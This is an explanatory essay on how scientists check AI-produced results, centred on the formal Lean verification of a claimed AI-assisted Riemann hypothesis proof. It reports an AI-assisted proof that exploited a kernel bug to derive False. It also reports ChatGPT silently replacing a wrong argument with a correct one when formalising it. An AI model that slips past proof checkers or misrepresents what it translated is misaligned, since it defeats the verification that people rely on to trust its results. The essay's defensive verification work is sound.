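# Checking scientific results from AI that reasons with unfamiliar concepts

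## What makes an AI's concepts unfamiliar, and what there is to check

AI systems now produce proofs, predicted protein shapes, game strategies and physical models that scientists can use before anyone can explain them. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose inner workings come mainly from training on data and only slightly from a designer's plan. A scientist has to check whether such a result is right, and often wants to understand the idea behind it. An early, fairly small example from physics shows most of the difficulty in doing this.

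*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in July 2022) describes a system that took in raw video of a moving object and returned a set of state variables. State variables are the numbers that together specify the state of a physical system at a given moment. A double pendulum, in which one rigid arm swings from the end of another, has four: the angle and angular velocity of each arm.

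Chen and colleagues filmed a real double pendulum 100 times and kept 20 of the videos for testing. They gave the program no physics or geometry. A first network learned to predict the next frames from the current ones. A statistical procedure then estimated the number of independent directions in which that network's internal numbers varied. (The number of points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r on a line and r² on a surface, so the rate of growth gives the dimension.) The estimate was 4.71. Chen and colleagues rounded it to four, the nearest even number, which is sensible for mechanical systems because each position comes with a velocity. A second network then compressed the description of the pendulum into four variables.

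The researchers could identify only two of the four variables, which roughly followed the angles of the arms (Columbia Engineering, 2022). They compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but a different set.

Later work has cleared up much of the mystery about the 2022 variables. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) showed that variables like those from 2022 jump about while the pendulum moves smoothly, and they added a penalty on jumps. In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) also penalised jumps, and could then write a learned variable as a formula in the angles of the two arms. They estimated the number of variables at 4.02, compared with 3.52 when they reran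 the 2022 method.

### From an input to activations

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer of many small units. A unit takes the numbers that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Take a unit with weights 2 and −1, a constant of 0, and a function that replaces negative sums by zero. If 3 and 4 arrive, its activation is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. For a whole layer,

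h = φ(Wx + b),

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b the constants, φ the fixed function and h the list of activations. Such a list is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. The pattern of numbers by which a network encodes an input internally is its representation of that input. In the second network of Chen and colleagues, successive layers had 128, 64, 32 and finally four units, and the activations of those last four were the state variables.

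Training sets a neural network's weights. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Students write this procedure themselves in a first course, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, but nobody can survey everything that governs the finished network's behaviour.

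One common way to examine a model's internals is to look for a concept vector, a direction in activation space along which some property of the input increases. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst collects examples that have the property, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random photographs. The analyst records one layer's activations for both sets and trains a simple classifier to separate them with a flat boundary. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary. A simple model that predicts a chosen property from activations, as this classifier does, is called a probe. *ConEx* (2026) uses an even simpler method, which subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it. If striped photographs average (5, 1) on two units and the others average (1, 1), the concept vector is (4, 0). The further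 a new photograph's activations lie in that direction, the more striped it counts as.

Both recipes start from examples that a person has already sorted, so they can find stripes only because someone knew about them. Finding a concept that nobody has named requires a different method.

### Why accuracy does not fix the categories

Training for accuracy scores only a model's output, and many different representations give the same output. Suppose one layer has activations h and the next multiplies them by a weight matrix W. If the first layer instead holds Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and the next multiplies by WA⁻¹, the result is WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, exactly as before. If two entries of h held a pendulum's angle and velocity, the same entries of Ah might hold their sum and difference. Both versions make the same error on every example, so more examples will not help distinguish them.

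*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves the general version. If several independent factors generate some data, then infinitely many other models, with those factors mixed together, generate data with exactly the same statistics. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says the original and mixed factors "look the same" to a learner that has only the data. The theorem applies to arbitrary data and to learners without any built-in preference. A preference that suits the data narrows the choice, as the penalty on jumps did for the pendulum.

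Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same image of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search through evolving images with no fixed target, and the other from ordinary training to reproduce the skull. Each unit's activations can also be drawn as an image, and these images differ greatly between the two networks. In the trained network, information about one regularity is scattered over several units, and unrelated features are tangled together. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but this remains a hypothesis because their evidence is from networks that draw a single image. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) restates the reason for expecting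 it, which is that tidy representations are rare among all those that solve a given problem.

Other evidence suggests that an AI's concepts might resemble ours. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 networks that take in molecules, materials or proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model, even though the models differed in design. If accuracy pushes networks towards one shared description of matter, human scientists may use that description too.

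I would be too quick to conclude that, as would anyone, because the comparison rests on distances.

Measures of this kind compare which inputs each model places near one another. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so two models can score as similar without having a single unit in common. Edamadaka and colleagues found that on structures far from the training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto a representation that carried little information. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is still an open question whether vision and language models converge beyond local neighbourhoods. Models that agree with one another may still not agree with people, since 59 models could share a regularity that no chemist has named.

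In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass human abilities, rather than close as models get larger. They reason that a system that can do what no person can probably uses distinctions that no person makes. They grant that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people. Their prediction assumes that human and machine concepts differ, and they do not measure the gap.

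### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

**A real regularity that nobody has named.** Eye specialists knew of no visible sign that separates a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell them apart from photographs of the back of the eye. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports 175,825 photographs and an accuracy of 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from another source. The fovea, the small pit at the centre of sharp vision, mattered for the predictions, but knowing this doesn't tell us what differs there. The eight-point drop in accuracy may mean that part of what the network picked up is specific to the original collection of photographs and not true of eyes in general.

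**Known quantities in unusual coordinates.** Here the pendulum belongs. No single variable matched a textbook quantity, but Chen and colleagues could calculate the known angles and velocities, with some error, from all four variables taken together. The information was ordinary and only its arrangement was strange. One of the smoother variables that Zhang and colleagues obtained, with θ₁ and θ₂ for the angles of the two arms, is approximately

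z = (0.2 sin(θ₁ − 0.34) + 0.47) sin(θ₁ − 0.17) + 0.047 (sin(θ₁ + 0.6) + 1) sin(θ₂ − 0.28) − 0.67.

The second term never exceeds about 0.09, so the expression is mostly the angle of the first arm with a little of the second mixed in. No physicist would choose it, but it contains no new physics, so "alternative physics" was too strong a name for what happened with the pendulum.

**The steps are familiar but too many to survey.** Every step in a network is multiplication, addition and a simple function. A person could do any one of them, but never all of them. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) describes this situation in computer simulations and calls it epistemic opacity, shortened here to opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know all the steps that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature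 makes it impossible to know all those steps. Ordinary opacity is common and can be temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that most people's computers are opaque to them in this sense. The pendulum variables were opaque to their discoverers in 2022, and a formula has made variables of that sort less opaque. Essential opacity remains however much anyone studies, because the computation is too long for any human to follow.

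A single system can be unfamiliar in more than one of these ways. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a long search through possible moves. A surprising move might come from a pattern without a name, from calculation, or from both, and each source needs a different remedy. An unnamed pattern needs a new word and examples to teach it. Odd coordinates need a translation, and a long chain of reasoning needs a shorter route or a machine to check the steps.

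### What counts as checking

What a check consists of depends on the output.

| Output | What would count as checking it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A program confirms that every step follows by the rules | The formal statement may not be the theorem people had in mind |
| Prediction | Someone measures the outcome in cases the predictor could not have seen | Accuracy may fail on other kinds of case |
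| Designed object, such as a molecule or a material | Someone makes it and tests whether it does its job | It may fail in conditions nobody tried |
| Formula | Someone compares it with data kept out of the fit, including data outside the original range | Other formulas may fit equally well |

People who build simulations make a related distinction between verification and validation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes verification as checking whether the program solves the model's equations, and validation as checking whether the model is good enough for the thing it represents. Once people agree that a proof's statement is the right one, the proof needs only something like verification, which is why a program can check a proof that no person has read. The other outputs are claims about the world, so checking them requires measurements.

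The pendulum study's predictions are easier to check than its count of variables. On test videos, the first network of Chen and colleagues predicted the angles of the two arms with average errors of 0.89 and 1.55 degrees, compared with 2.39 and 3.12 degrees for simply extending the current motion. Anyone can judge those errors without knowing how the network works. We know the right number of variables for a pendulum from physics, but nobody knows it for a fire. The 2022 program returned 24 from video of flames, according to Columbia Engineering. Zhang and colleagues got about 8 with their own method and about 10 when they reran the old one. Good predictions do not establish which count is right.

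Establishing that a result is correct is therefore separate from recovering the idea behind it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) uses this distinction to argue that opacity is a concern chiefly when scientists treat a network's output as a claim that needs justification. If they treat the output as a suggestion and test it by ordinary means, they don't need to explain where it came from.

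Either job can succeed while the other fails. Suppose a machine takes a whole number and returns another that is supposed to always be prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. Given 39, it returns 1,601. A person can confirm that 1,601 is prime by checking that none of the twelve primes below 40 divides it evenly, but this teaches them nothing about how the machine found it. Now suppose someone opens the machine and finds the rule, n² + n + 41. They fully understand the idea, but the claim that the output is always prime is false. Every input from 0 to 39 does give a prime, so forty checks would have passed. The rule makes the failure easy to see, because at n = 40 it gives 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41.

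## Checking a proof that no one has read

Forty correct primes could not establish that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because the claim was about every whole number. A proof covers every case, but someone used to have to read it to find out whether it was sound. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of computer code, with no accompanying paper. Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. A day after the release, the communities that maintain the software used to check it announced that they had full confidence in the proof.

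The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex values of s. The function encodes the distribution of the primes. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros) and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros have real part 1/2. If they do, the number of primes up to a given size is always as close to its expected value as possible.

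### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Proofs in Lean are formal proofs, meaning a program can check every step.

A Lean theorem has a name, a statement and a proof, in that order. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) gives a minimal example: `theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`. The statement, 2 = 2, comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof hasn't been written yet, and `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, even a false one such as 2 = 3. Because the statement and the proof are separate, a person can judge the statement without reading the proof, however long the proof is.

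The checker relies on types. Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, the number 5 has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Suppose one expression has the type "for every n, if 4 divides n, then n is even" and another has the type "4 divides 12". Applying the first to 12 and then to the second gives an expression of type "12 is even". If the second expression is instead a proof that 5 divides 10, the types do not match and the checker rejects the result. For a long proof, the checker works out the type of each piece from the types of its parts and compares the final type with the theorem's statement.

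A part of Lean called the kernel does this. Users rarely write the full expressions themselves. They write short commands called tactics, and other parts of Lean search for an expression that proves the statement. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. Because the kernel examines only the finished expression, its check doesn't depend on whether the tactics have bugs or how an AI found the proof.

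Even so, "the proof is checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. In a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask before accepting this claim. They matter most for code written by AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious proofs, which are written to mislead, and recommends its strictest checks for both.

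### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that compiles and looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice this particular mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author had written "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no n would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof from which we would learn nothing about Fermat's equation. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not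 that the statement means what its reader thinks it means.

So people must read the statement and every definition it uses, which can be long. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines just to state it. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter to its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and he thought the strongest evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is good evidence against a mistake like the one with zero, but weaker evidence against a statement that is too easy.

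Sometimes the code leaves out the main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

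The Riemann hypothesis is in a much better position because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the true zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere. The statement takes up two lines of code. A person still has to trust or read Mathlib's definition of ζ, but none of the 17 million lines affects what the theorem means.

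Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems. One is the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. People often call this claim the generalised Riemann hypothesis, although that name can also include wider families of functions that the proof does not cover.

### Does the code compile?

A Lean project compiles when Lean can translate all of its files into kernel expressions and check them without errors. Very large proofs are hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine, because unknown code can in theory delete files. His machine then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could claim nothing until he had seen the code compile, so the company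 lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) compiled with zero errors on the day of the release. Dozens of other people then compiled the modules and got the same exported proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November. One build took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, as Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for a Chinese technology outlet.

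Compiling is a weak test on its own. A file full of `sorry` compiles, though with warnings, and a correct proof of the wrong theorem also compiles.

### Does the code prove that statement?

One of the 175,187 files could redefine the zeta function. If it defined ζ as a function that always equals 1, ζ would have no zeros, so a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially true but look normal. No human could rule this out by reading 17 million lines.

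The solution is to state the theorems in a separate file that the suspect code can't change. Volunteers wrote such a file, called the challenge, which imports only Mathlib and has `sorry` in place of each proof. A program then compares each statement in the challenge, including the definitions it depends on, with what the submitted code proves. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, both found an exact match for the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files the proof relies on were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

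A proof can also cheat by assuming what it should prove. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and an unfinished proof shows up in that list because Lean records `sorry` as an axiom. For all five theorems the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a collection is not empty, one can pick a member of it.
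- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects land in the same group.

Mathematicians use all three as a matter of course. An extra axiom could have been anything, including the Riemann hypothesis itself.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

All of this depends on the kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel turned out to have a hole in it.

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`, but it was not valid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). In logic anything follows from a falsehood, so a kernel that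 accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after the report.

The bug was in how the kernel handled some types that are defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the containing type (the list, in this example) had a parameter that none of its building rules mentioned, the kernel left that parameter out of the auxiliary type and never checked it. Someone could put an ill-typed expression there and use it to derive False. Triggering the bug required code that sent the definition straight to the kernel, because in ordinary Lean code other parts of the program caught the bad expression first.

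More worryingly, a second checker also accepted the false proof. Nanoda is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. It checked the spot that the official kernel missed, but an outdated version had a different bug, and the false proof used an expression that neither kernel caught. The nanoda bug had been public and fixed for about a week when the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Two kernels still gave more protection than one, because the proof had to get past two unrelated bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

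De Moura refused to ban the kind of code that reached the bug. An attacker could still write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so a kernel has to reject bad input from any source. His team patched the kernel instead and searched for more mistakes with the help of an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found several, all of which nanoda caught.

The longer-term remedy was a checker with a proof that it works. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried a program that would justify each step in set theory, but it was too slow for practical use (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner, 2026). He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method cannot accept a proof of False. Lean has included con-leche since October. *Lean Now Ships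 with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The guarantee covers con-leche's method, but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to show that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two compilers are unlikely to share a mistake. The guarantee is also somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. This would matter only in the unlucky case that a kernel bug let through a false proof of con-leche's soundness and con-leche then failed on some other theorem.

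The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a hard test for all of these programs. Maier noted that some of the proof's code skips Lean's usual front-end checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The volunteers therefore exported the proof as inert data, about 62 gigabytes when unpacked, so that no program hidden in the source could interfere with a checker. The results by 22 November, mostly from Sutherland, were as follows.

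| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, module by module | The official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Independent kernel in Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro's kernel in Lean | Accepted all modules; five passed only with a higher limit on steps |
| con-leche | Kernel in Lean with a soundness proof | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
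| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted the export |

Older copies of con-leche and con-ron had given no verdict because they did not support one type that the proof uses. No checker rejected the proof. According to Maier, the official kernel's slower run over the single exported file was still in progress on the morning of 22 November.

Claude contributed to the proof, to con-leche, and to the checks that Sutherland ran with the coding tool Claude Code. This would be a concern if there had been no other checks, but nanoda and lean4lean are separate work, and anyone can download the export and run a checker on it, as many people did. Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, according to slides from Lean (2026), and here all the kernels agreed. Breitner's Kernel Arena, a public collection, now has 36 checkers. Breitner has not yet seen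 an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

### When a written proof and a Lean proof differ

Many AI results arrive as a paper with Lean code attached. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why the code may not certify the paper. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can succeed by changing the argument without saying so.

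They begin with a school-level example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 satisfies p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. This is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The wrong proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that the translation compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

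Their main case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down, or blow up, in finite time. OpenAI proved that it can, and published a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two.

One step in the paper has to undo a derivative, which means finding a function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is a given function F on a doubly periodic plane. The standard method is to write F as a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂) and divide the size of each wave by a number that depends on k. That number can be small, so the division can magnify a wave by up to a constant times (1 + |k|). If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the answer weakens this decay by m powers,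 and the division weakens it by one more, which leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions the number of frequencies of size about r grows like r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite, and four extra derivatives are therefore enough.

The corresponding Lean theorem requires five. It uses a cruder argument, in which the leftover decay has exponent 4 rather than 3, so its estimate is weaker than the paper's. In a second, deeper mismatch, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region by a formula in one quantity, whereas the Lean bound also involves another quantity. The Lean bound comes from a substantially different argument, and neither bound easily implies the other.

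This does not put the theorem in doubt. The Lean proof reaches blow-up with five derivatives, so the result evidently doesn't need the sharper estimate. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper's own argument is correct. They argue that nobody can infer this from the Lean code, and that the paper needs the same scrutiny from reviewers as any other. The correctness of the paper's argument matters because mathematicians reuse intermediate results, and somebody might need the estimate with four derivatives.

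They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Because this result concerns the hardest texts anyone could write, it rules out a translator that works on every text but has little bearing on the chances of success with a carefully written paper, where a reader can compare the two versions line by line, as they did.

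The Riemann hypothesis proof had no paper for its code to disagree with. It also left mathematicians with nothing to read.

### Recovering the argument

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested" in his post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. It had a human-readable paper as well as a formal proof. The second was Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's proof of blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations, which was separate from OpenAI's. Its general strategy was clear and followed a route experts had expected, but it still needed a properly written paper. The third was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was enormous and existed only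 in Lean. All three results had formal proofs, so the ranking did not reflect how certain they were.

People can digest an AI's proof quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic puzzle about satisfying a list of logical conditions, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Refuting the hypothesis requires an algorithm and an argument that it is fast, and people could probably simplify the proof so soon because they had a single construction to work on.

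The Riemann proof was far larger. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines and puts the longest chain of imports at 203 files. The files had almost no comments. Alpöge said that a prose version was about 60,000 pages long and that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

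Most of this code turned out to be more familiar than it looked. According to Jay, a volunteer project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for it, and many of those are established theories that a specialist would recognise but nobody had yet written in Lean. So the difficulty was largely that there were too many familiar steps to survey. But deleting the code that the final theorems never use would save only about 8%, and the volunteers' trimmed version never compiled.

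#### What the proof does

The best short account of the strategy is *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas that divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean source. It starts from a sum over the primes,

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The last two terms remove the steady growth, so that what remains is mostly fluctuation. Every zero ρ of the zeta function contributes a wave −y^ρ/(ρ(ρ − 1)) to it, and the height of the wave grows like y raised to the real part of ρ. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, every wave from a nontrivial zero grows only like √y, and G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a constant. At y = 1,000,000 that is about 46 either way.

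A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually spoil this, because its wave grows like y^0.6. The proof excludes such zeros by showing that certain combinations of sums like G stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), for every small ε, for all x from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. With ε = 0.01 the bound is x^0.59, which a wave that grows like x^0.6 must eventually exceed. An upper bound alone is enough, roughly because a wave rises as well as falls. The combinations have positive weights, so a zero's contribution cannot cancel out. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs every nontrivial zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so if there are none to the right, they all lie on the line.

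This half of the argument uses fairly classical methods. The atlas reports that two kernels separately checked its central deduction, but both checks assume the ceiling, which is the hard part.

Here Alpöge drew on Stepanov's method, which other mathematicians had used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. In its simplest form, the method bounds the number N of points on a curve by finding a polynomial of degree d that vanishes m times over at each point. A polynomial cannot have more zeros, counted with repetition, than its degree, so mN ≤ d. This gives N ≤ d/m, which is a better bound when m is larger. For ordinary whole numbers, however, "vanishing m times over" has no obvious meaning. According to Alpöge's account, which Maier summarises, Claude had the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift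 is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the prime sum, so a sum over a million numbers needs about a thousand lifts.

Theta lifts were a standard tool, but nobody had thought to chain so many of them together for this purpose. If the proof contains an unfamiliar concept, it is probably in this chaining.

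#### Shorter and more readable versions

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide with Claude and two other AI systems. He posted a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. The guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of them outright, but it works through the simplest case in full. A mathematician who reads the guide will see how the steps of the argument connect, but has to take the thirteen hypotheses on trust or look for them in the Lean code.

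On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released *grh-lean*, which rewrites the formal proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. It builds from scratch in one to two hours on a fairly ordinary computer. Its five statements are identical to the old ones, so nobody had to study their meaning again, and the same tools could check the new proof. By the next day Rubinstein had run all six kernels that come with Lean, including the official one. All six accepted the proof, taking five hours in total.

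Formal proof is a big reason this was so fast. Normally, anyone who cuts a long argument by 99% has to worry about breaking it. In Lean, an author can delete whole theories, try another route and have the kernel check whether the theorem still holds, without first understanding all of the original. Alpöge himself had guessed that most of the original was unnecessary.

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis on program understanding in the 1980s, suggests that length is a reasonable first measure of how hard a proof is to understand. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) proposes replacing repeated passages with a single definition and counting a proof's length relative to a shared library, so that known concepts add nothing to the count. The original proof looks worse by this measure than it is, since much of its length was material missing from the library. Sernau's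 release also shows a limit of this measure. Its edition for human readers has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as its compact edition, because it has clearer structure and more explanation. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria besides size.

Lines of Lean also don't convert reliably into lines of prose. Jay estimated that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, but based this on the joke figure of 250,000 pages. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 300. Neither number is much help in predicting how long a finished paper will be.

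On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, as Plus Maths reported in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which starts from Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. She samples the prime sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on) and shows that this is enough to detect any zero to the right of the line. This gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a single remaining estimate, which she states in a cleaner form but does not prove.

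Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses and Holtz's missing bound are both on the arithmetic side of the argument, where the atlas also places the difficulty. Two weeks after the release, people could follow the steps from the ceiling to the theorem, but they still had to rely on the kernels for the ceiling itself.

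## Checking predicted protein structures

Only a measurement can conclusively confirm a predicted protein structure, whereas a kernel can certify a proof. Measuring one protein's structure can take months or years, while a neural network can predict it in minutes or hours. Biologists now have more than a billion predictions and will never measure most of these proteins, so they need ways to decide which predictions to rely on, and for what purposes.

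A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. A structure-prediction program takes the amino acid sequence, written as a string of letters, and returns three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms. The usual unit of distance is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

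### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

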